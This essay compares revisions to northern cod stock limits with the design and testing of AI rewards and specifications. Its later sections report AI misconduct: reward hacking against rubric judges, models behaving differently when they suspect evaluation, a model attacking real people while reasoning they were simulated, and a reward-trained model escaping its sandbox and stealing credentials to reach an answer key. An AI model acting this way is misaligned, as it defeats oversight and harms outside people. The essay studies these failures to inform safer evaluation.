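| Spawning stock in | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 kt | 541 kt | 284 kt |
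| 2023 | 425 kt | 496 kt | 291 kt |
| 2024 | 342 kt | 444 kt | 338 kt |
| 2025 | | 524 kt | 449 kt |
| 2026 | | | 542 kt |

According to the 2024 assessment, the stock had shrunk by a quarter in two years. In the 2025 assessment, it had hardly changed since 2022, and in the 2026 assessment, it had nearly doubled since 2022.

Much of the last change seems to come from the tagging data. Scientists release tagged cod, and fishers send in the tags they find. Catches had risen, so more tags should have come back, but they didn't. In the model, few returned tags imply light fishing, which conflicted with the reported catches and the surveys. The scientists temporarily left out all tagging data since 2020, which made the estimates more stable from year to year.

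The new estimates for 2022 to 2025 were all lower than the previous ones, so the revision doesn't look like an attempt to make the stock appear healthier. But nobody knows why the tags stopped coming back. Fishers may be reporting fewer of them, or tagging crews may have missed the north, where cod seem to be increasing. Or the survey may now catch a different share of the stock, in which case the scientists removed the wrong data. In 2025 Fisheries and Oceans Canada had concluded that its model tended to underestimate the stock, but the next revision lowered the estimates.

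### How a weaker stock can get a better rating

In the 2026 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the stock's perceived status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass alone supports. Two years earlier, it had described one mechanism. Higher natural mortality lowers BMSY, which lowers the limit, so the same weight of cod gets a better rating.

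When scarce food raised the imaginary stock's natural mortality by 0.2 a year, its BMSY fell from 500 to 250 kt. A limit set at 40% of BMSY would therefore fall from 200 to 100 kt. A stock of 180 kt would go from 0.9 to 1.8 times its limit, although it had not grown and its fish were dying faster.

Regular and colleagues list several inputs that matter besides natural mortality: the weight and maturity of cod at each age, the sizes the fleet catches, and the recruitment curve. Northern cod have become lighter for their age since 2015. The department doesn't report how much each input contributed to the cuts to the limit, but natural mortality has recently been falling, so it can't explain every cut.

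### Regular's case for a steadier limit

Paul Regular, a department scientist who worked on the new model, advised against a limit based on BMSY. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, proposed using the spawning stock that produces half the maximum recruitment. The recruitment curve has the form

R = αS/(1 + βS),

where R is the number of recruits and S is the spawning stock. As S grows, R approaches α/β, and it reaches half of that when S = 1/β. The limit therefore depends on one parameter of one curve.

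He argued mainly that the recruitment-based limit was more stable. Across three versions of the model with different assumptions about natural mortality, it varied by 48 kt, while the limit at 40% of BMSY varied by about 260 kt. BMSY also depends on which years scientists average. In one version, the choice of years changed BMSY by about a million tonnes, enough to move the limit based on it by 400 kt. Official guidance didn't settle which years to use, because one document recommends the longest possible record and another recommends prevailing conditions.

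A limit is supposed to mark the point of serious harm, and Regular doubted that a number so sensitive to assumptions could do that. He suggested keeping MSY for yearly catch advice, where changing conditions ought to matter. The reviewers preferred BMSY because it also accounts for what happens to fish after birth, including how long they survive to spawn. Regular conceded this advantage and noted that both percentages, his 50% and the policy's 40%, are subjective.

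His limit would not necessarily have been stricter. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier part of the same series, gives the curve's parameters for several versions. In one of them, 1/β is about 167 kt, well below every limit the department has used. The department adopted a different version, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that either method would have taken the stock out of the critical zone in 2021. The critical rating had depended on the average biomass of the 1980s, and the longer record gave scientists a reason to stop using that average.

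### Is the stock healthy?

Two conservation groups objected to the new rating. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that the threshold for "healthy" is 270 kt below the former limit for "critical". It also argues that scientists set the limit, whereas managers, who are open to industry pressure, set the healthy threshold. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the classification has changed more than the amount of cod in the sea.

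Their arithmetic is right. From 2021 to 2026 the official ratio rose more than fourfold, from 0.52 to 2.28. The published biomass estimates rose by about a third, from 411 to 542 kt, while the limit fell by 70%. But Oceana Canada goes too far when it denies any meaningful increase in cod. The latest assessment, which lowers the estimates for earlier years, shows the stock growing by a third during 2024 and by a fifth during 2025. This recovery is real if leaving out the tags was correct.

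Defenders of the rating also argue that the old limit was too high for the sea as it is now. Capelin are still far less numerous than before the collapse. One scientist interviewed by Sustainable Fisheries UW was very confident that no management strategy could make the stock much larger under current conditions. He was also satisfied that it was well above the size at which a small population loses its ability to recover. Regular found no sign of that threshold in the data, though he thought this was probably because the stock had never fallen low enough to reveal it.

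Fishers broadly agree with the new rating. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, quotes a skipper who landed over 60,000 pounds of cod in three days in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). A year earlier, the union's *2J3KL Cod Assessment Highlights DFO’s Failure to Predict Stock Status* (2025) complained that the department kept predicting declines that fishers did not see. The 2026 assessment supports the union on that point. But good catches where cod gather are weak evidence about the whole stock, as the northern cod fishery showed in the 1980s. Inshore fishers based their warnings then on falling catches, whereas the union now stands to gain a larger quota.

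The dispute over the quota is narrower than the dispute over the word "healthy". Oceans North (2026) accepts that the stock is rebuilding, but had asked the department to hold total removals at 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. The union's president defended the increase because it keeps the harvest rate at 12%. The assessment partly supports both sides. With removals of about 64,000 tonnes a year, close to the new total, the stock has a 60% chance of being healthy in 2029 and a 5% chance of being critical. It also has a 44% chance of being smaller than in 2026, compared with 36% if removals had stayed the same. These odds assume average capelin numbers and don't account for the uncertainty in those numbers. Oceans North also points out that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch, which the department has just allowed to expand.

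### The cod to the south

3Ps, a neighbouring cod stock off southern Newfoundland, still has a limit based on recruitment. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) gives a limit of 66 kt, the biomass below which scientists have seen only poor recruitment. The stock has been in the critical zone since 2000, and its biomass of 26.7 kt is 40% of the limit.

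The type of limit probably explains some of the difference between northern cod and neighbouring stocks. Cod aged six and over in 3Ps now weigh 57% less than in the mid-1980s, and smaller fish tend to lower BMSY, so a limit set at 40% of BMSY might have fallen there too. But the stocks also differ regardless of the limit used. Northern cod produce about 80% as many young as before the collapse. In 3Ps, recruitment is about 40% of its long-term average, and the latest revisions lowered the biomass estimates.

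The southern stock also shows what can happen after a fishery reopens. Its moratorium ended in 1997, and by 1999 fishing mortality had risen to 0.3 and the stock was shrinking. It has never returned to its 1999 size.

### When should a target follow the climate?

If a warmer sea can no longer support a stock at its former size, a target based on past conditions may be out of reach. Managers who insist on it could keep a fishery closed indefinitely for no benefit. But Cody Szuwalski and colleagues warned in *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets* that lowering the target for a stock weakened by climate change can mean fishing it harder just when it is under stress.

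We can use the imaginary stock to see when each danger matters. Its sloping rule allows a fishing rate of 0.16 above 400 kt, and less as the stock falls toward 200 kt, where fishing stops. These thresholds are 80% and 40% of the original BMSY, like Canada's. The table compares keeping the rule, lowering only its thresholds in proportion to BMSY, and lowering both the thresholds and the fishing rate. In the last column, natural mortality rises by 0.2 and later returns to normal, but managers never change the rule back.

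| Response to higher natural mortality | Mortality rises by 0.2 | Mortality rises by 0.3 | Mortality rises by 0.2, then returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 300 kt, yields 24 kt a year | 217 kt, yields 3 kt | 600 kt, yields 96 kt |
| Lower the thresholds only | 180 kt, yields 23 kt | 72 kt, yields 5 kt | 600 kt, yields 96 kt |
| Lower the thresholds and the fishing rate | 300 kt, yields 24 kt | 150 kt, yields 6 kt | 800 kt, yields 64 kt |

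With the smaller change, a complete revision gains nothing, because the old rule reaches the same result. With the larger change, the old rule yields only half the catch the stock could supply, so a revision is worthwhile if the change lasts. If it doesn't, managers who forget to reverse the revision lose a third of the catch.

Lowering only the thresholds is a bad choice in both cases where the change lasts. In the case with the smaller change, it leaves 40% fewer fish and still yields slightly less. Canada has come close to doing this. Northern cod's limit has fallen with each of the three assessments since the 2023 review, but as of 2026 the department has defined neither a target biomass nor a maximum fishing rate for the stock. The actual fishing rate is still low, so this gap has not harmed the stock.

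The cause of a fall in productivity also matters, because fishing itself can make a stock less productive by removing its old fish or its prey. If managers lower the target whenever productivity falls, the target will come to reflect past overfishing, and each generation of managers may accept a poorer sea as normal. A case for moving the target should therefore rest on evidence about the ocean, such as temperature or plankton, and not just on the stock's failure to grow. Even with that evidence, there is a reason to keep the limit where it is, since a less productive stock takes longer to recover from a mistake. Regular's proposal would have allowed this by holding the limit steady while catch advice followed conditions.

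### Rewards that an agent can change

AI developers usually treat a reward as fixed, but the people whose wishes it represents change their minds, and an AI system can cause them to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) analyses both problems. In its model, a variable θ describes what a person currently wants, and the agent's actions can affect θ as well as the rest of the world. The reward at step t is R(s, a; θₜ), where s is the state and a is the action.

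Once θ can change, "do what the person wants" can mean several things. Suppose a coastal town rates its fishery each year by dividing the stock by the size that people consider normal. At first people consider 600 kt normal, but an agent holds the stock at 300 kt. After twenty years, they consider 300 kt normal.

- By the standard of each year, the rating climbs from 0.5 to 1 with no more fish in the sea.
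- By the original standard, it stays at 0.5. This gives the agent no reason to change people's expectations, but if the climate has made 600 kt impossible, the agent will chase a goal that the town has sensibly given up.
- By the final standard, every year scores 1, including the early years when people were unhappy.

An agent that writes the town's yearly fishery report could raise its score under the first or last standard by leaving out the old figures. It could do this without intending to deceive, because training would favour whatever reports led to higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues show that common training methods can reward this kind of influence even when nobody intends them to.

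Another option is to judge the agent against how people's views would have changed without it. This allows for honest changes of mind, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either left the agent some incentive to influence people in ways they might not want or made it too cautious to be useful. They also considered making agents short-sighted, since persuasion takes time to work, but in a fishery a short-sighted agent would be more likely to deplete the stock.

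An agent can influence a reference point without influencing any people. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for the ratio of the stock to its limit, and scientists recalculate the limit every year from the fish in the sea. If catching the largest cod lowers the average weight at each age, and BMSY falls as a result, the agent gains from making the fish smaller. A fixed limit removes this incentive, as does one that depends only on things the agent can't affect, such as water temperature.

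### Revising a published specification

Some AI developers publish the standards they want their models to meet. OpenAI released the first version of its *Model Spec* in May 2024 and a much longer one in February 2025. The company keeps dated versions and a list of changes, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. Fisheries and Oceans Canada also published its reasons for changing northern cod's limit, in more technical detail than most AI companies offer.

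But a record of the wording doesn't show whether a model has improved. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI instructed models not to be sycophantic, yet two months later it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. The standard used in training had moved away from the published one, which stayed the same.

Scores can also mislead when the standard changes. Suppose an old model passes 80% of the tests for the old specification, and a new model passes 90% of the tests for a new one. The new model might still pass only 75% of the old tests. The developer can check by running both models on both sets of tests. Some drop on the old tests may be intended if the revision removed a rule that people disliked, and the developer can then point to that rule.

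In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it asks current models for feedback on the document. This feedback could expose unclear or contradictory passages that people missed. It also makes the standard influenceable in Carroll's sense, because a model might favour wording that is easier for it to satisfy. A record of which changes a model suggested would let outsiders check for this.

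### Tests for an honest revision

A revision can be both justified and convenient, so we learn little about whether it was justified from the motives of the people who made it. It is more useful to ask how they made it and what they would have done if the result had been unwelcome.

| Question | Northern cod | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Did they report the status on both scales? | Yes in the 2023 review (0.52 and 1.16), no in the three assessments since | Run old and new models on old and new tests |
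| Did they recalculate earlier years with the new method? | Yes, in every assessment | Rescore earlier models |
| Did they draw the line before seeing the result? | Not for the healthy zone | Set the pass mark before the evaluation |
| Does evidence outside the formula agree? | Partly: more young fish and capelin, but missing tags and smaller cod | Use tests and user reports that played no part in training |
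| Did they wait before acting on the better rating? | No, the commercial quota tripled in two years | Delay a wider release until a second evaluation |
| Has the method ever made the status look worse? | Not so far, as the limit has fallen at every update | Look for a revision that lowered the current model's score |

Reporting both scales is the easiest of these. In 2026 the department could have written that the stock was at 2.28 times the current limit and about 0.69 times the one it used until 2023. Readers who thought the old limit obsolete could have ignored the second number. Reports should also include the old scale for long enough to show a trend, since a single comparison in the year of the change is easy to forget.

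The last question takes longer to answer, but northern cod may soon provide a case. In 2025 natural mortality was well below its average since 1995, and the cod were no longer unusually thin. If good conditions last and the fish also grow heavier for their age, BMSY should eventually rise, and the limit with it. The rise would be slow, because the department averages these inputs over the whole record since 1954. With a higher limit, the same weight of cod would get a worse rating, and the department would have to announce the change to people who have just had their quota raised.

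## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Northern cod's rating improved partly because scientists changed a formula, but the earlier collapse also involved a government that set quotas higher than scientists advised. If most collapses happened because governments ignored their scientists, the fisheries record mainly shows the effects of ignoring advice and offers few lessons for people who write reward functions for AI.

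### Bad targets or ignored advice?

Governments do often ignore the advice. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, compared 79 quotas for 2026 with the advice from ICES. They found 31 in line with it and 46 not, and could not score the other two. The number in line had risen from 26 in 2021 to 36 in 2024 and 2025. Some of the 46 were within the advice on paper, but Gilmour and Bell also fail a quota if fleets have habitually caught more than ICES advised and nobody has agreed on measures to stop it.

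In the clearest recent case, ICES advised cutting the northeast Atlantic mackerel catch by 70% for 2026, from 576,968 to 174,357 tonnes. Saving Seafood blames years of overfishing on continual disagreements between the countries that share the stock. Most members of the regional fisheries commission then opposed a quota in line with the advice, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). World Fishing reports that 81% of the EU's 2026 catch limits for the Atlantic stocks it manages alone followed the MSY advice. The EU and British counts use different methods, but the gap between them suggests that sharing a stock matters a great deal.

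To tell a bad target from a disobeyed one, we can ask what would have happened if everyone had complied. Northern cod would still have been overfished before 1989. Hutchings and colleagues report that in 1986 the government's advisory committee recalculated the catches that would have met its target and found them 30 to 70% lower than the catches it had advised. Following the advice exactly would therefore have meant catching 1.4 to 3.3 times as much as the target allowed. FishSec's *Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice* (2025), a briefing by environmental groups, similarly attributes Europe's overfishing to flaws in ICES's advice as well as to quotas set above it.

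Disobedience can also come from a gap in the objective. As Larkin complained, MSY does not specify who gets the fish. Suppose four countries accept the scientific estimate that the imaginary 500 kt stock can supply 100 kt a year, but they claim 40, 30, 30 and 30% of that catch. Together they catch 130 kt, so the stock starts shrinking by 30 kt a year.

The objection holds for mackerel and for Canada's cod quotas from 1989 to 1991, but not for earlier cod quotas. It also weakens any claim that MSY alone depleted fish stocks, especially since many stocks have recovered under catch limits based on MSY.

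The objection matters less for AI, because training pushes a model toward whatever the reward specification scores highly, and no minister can overrule it. But a good reward does not guarantee a good model. Maier and colleagues point out that training is always imperfect, since the data are finite, the model can represent only some behaviours, and the search for the best one stops early. As with cod, a developer can therefore ask whether perfect pursuit of the reward would have been acceptable.

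### Fish cannot recognise a survey

The fishing fleet is a closer counterpart to an AI agent than the cod are, because the fleet responds to rules. Cod do not know what the quota is and do not try to influence surveys.

Even the fleet is an imperfect counterpart to an AI agent. Fisheries scientists can check what skippers have done by counting fish in research trawls on a fixed grid, which skippers can do little to influence. But a developer testing an AI agent is often measuring the behaviour of the agent itself, which can act strategically and may notice the test.

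*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

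Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 96% of tests. The tests would then show cheating on only 0.4% of tasks, one twenty-fifth of the real rate. This example is deliberately pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently.

Developers need to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and they have published little about that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2, notes that the model's internal signs of suspicion were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model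 would otherwise have made. The 43% and the 96% come from different sets of tests, so they cannot be combined.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

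This objection therefore holds against any direct comparison between fish and AI agents. The fisheries record supports measuring what the agent cannot influence, but it offers no method for testing an agent that recognises the test. A developer whose agent sets quotas is in a better position than most, because the number of fish in next summer's trawl does not depend on whether the agent believes it is being watched. That advantage disappears if the agent also chooses where the survey ships go or cleans the data. An agent that mistook a real sea for a simulated one could also do damage long before the survey revealed it.

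### Rubrics, principles and human judgement

A fishery managed for MSY has one numerical target, whereas AI developers now also train models on written principles, human judgement and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. These additions should make it harder for a model to score well without meeting the goal.

But training still needs a number. In the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion k, and the reward is

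R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

Here sₖ is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 if not, and wₖ is its weight. A rubric for an agent that manages the imaginary stock might give three points for landing at least 95 kt a year, two for keeping at least 500 kt in the sea, and one for a yearly report that discusses predators. An agent that holds the stock at 600 kt, lands 96 kt and writes a good paragraph about predators earns full marks, even though predators that need 600 kt of this fish still die out.

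Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found both a measurement problem and an omission problem in real training, as reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubrics. A panel of three stronger models then checked the criteria that, according to its judge, the trained model had newly satisfied.

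With the weak judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria at the first check and 65% by the end. In a typical error, the judge credited an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the benchmark score kept rising.

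Better judging did not fix the rubric's omissions. Judges that used the rubric preferred the model trained with a strong judge to the untrained model, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This is like managing a fish stock with an excellent survey but no count of its predators. The judges were all AI models with their own biases, so the result shows that two ways of scoring disagree but does not establish that quality fell.

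Human judgement has a mixed record too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a 2025 Anthropic study of models that learned to reward hack in the kind of training the company uses for its products. The models became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats, where it was easiest to check, but not from more complex tasks.

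In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version before this training had done none of these things. The trained model appeared aligned where there was no obvious grader to satisfy. OpenAI calls this pattern reward-seeking, meaning that a model represents its grader internally and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards.

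Qi and colleagues deliberately chose the flawed environments, so their result shows what careless training can produce, not what usually happens. It is unclear how common the problem is. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each found an exception in one company's models. Rogero also cites a third study that found the opposite.

Developers also have countermeasures. One is to tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that cheating does not teach it to break instructions. Rogero considers this one of the more successful methods, though it has known gaps. *Rubric Dropout* trains on a different random selection of criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues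 (2026) give a judge known biases and watch for when a model starts to exploit them. Fisheries scientists similarly test harvest rules against surveys with a bias they have chosen.

Rubrics and human feedback reduce the problem of using a single number as the objective, but they don't eliminate it. Of the fisheries targets, they most resemble optimum yield, except that a rubric states its weights, so anyone can check a decision against those weights.

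### One trial a year or millions

Suppose managers want to know whether a new policy has made a stock 5% larger. If each yearly survey is typically 10% off, they need about 32 years of surveys under each policy for the difference to be twice its typical error, even if the stock is otherwise steady. An AI developer can run a million tasks. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would then appear about 100 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 10%.

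This difference gives AI developers less excuse than fisheries managers for leaving a reward untested. They can also undo mistakes faster. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while northern cod took 24 years after the 1992 fishery closure to leave the critical zone, even under the new, lower limit for that zone.

More trials reduce random error, but they cannot remove a bias that all of them share, just as averaging two abundance indices cannot. In the forecast trap, a manager who relied on a million simulated years of Model A would still hold the stock at 250 kt, half the best size. A developer can also leave relevant records out of its search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems. The search found three cases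 but missed a fourth because it overlooked some transcripts with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Some effects of ordinary software are also slow. Maier and colleagues discuss "performativity", in which a system changes the data it learns from. For example, recommendations can gradually alter what people want to watch, so millions of old trials describe users whose tastes the system has since changed.

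An AI agent that manages a living system loses most of the advantage in speed. It can practise on simulated fish as often as the developer likes, but the sea gives it one real result a year. If the developer updates the agent every week, it will go through 1,092 updates in the 21 years that the predators in the earlier example take to fall by half. Running agents in several fisheries at once helps less than it seems to, because a warm year can affect them all. For n stocks whose good and bad years have correlation ρ, the number of independent stocks that would be equally informative is

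n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 20 stocks and ρ = 0.3, that is about three.

### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about measurement and omission apply to AI in general, because they hold whenever something pursues a proxy. But the lessons about catch rates and waiting depend on biology, so they apply mainly where an AI system acts on something that grows.

| Lesson from fisheries | AI acting on a living system | Other AI |
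|---|---|---|
| Check the proxy against a measurement the actor cannot influence | Yes, if the agent does not run the survey | Yes, but harder, because a model may recognise the test |
| Look for valued things that the objective omits | Yes | Yes, including when the objective is a long rubric |
| Test the objective in worlds that break its assumptions | Yes, then confirm slowly in the real system | Yes, and far more cheaply |
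| Take a share of the stock, and a smaller share when it is low | Yes | No, unless the system uses up something that regrows |
| Choose the discount rate with the system's growth rate in mind | Yes | Only where actions have slow effects |
| Wait years before judging a change | Often | Rarely, except for slow effects on people |
| Use customary thresholds, such as 40% of BMSY or a tenth of the initial slope | No | No |

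The thresholds in the last row are conventions that suited particular stocks and models. A developer who copied one into a reward would have no evidence that it suited the new system, and even an agent that manages fish needs thresholds tested for its own stock. The mackerel dispute has few lessons for developers, whether or not their agents manage fish. No reward specification can make countries agree on their shares, and an agent that calculated the perfect quota would still depend on those countries to keep to it.
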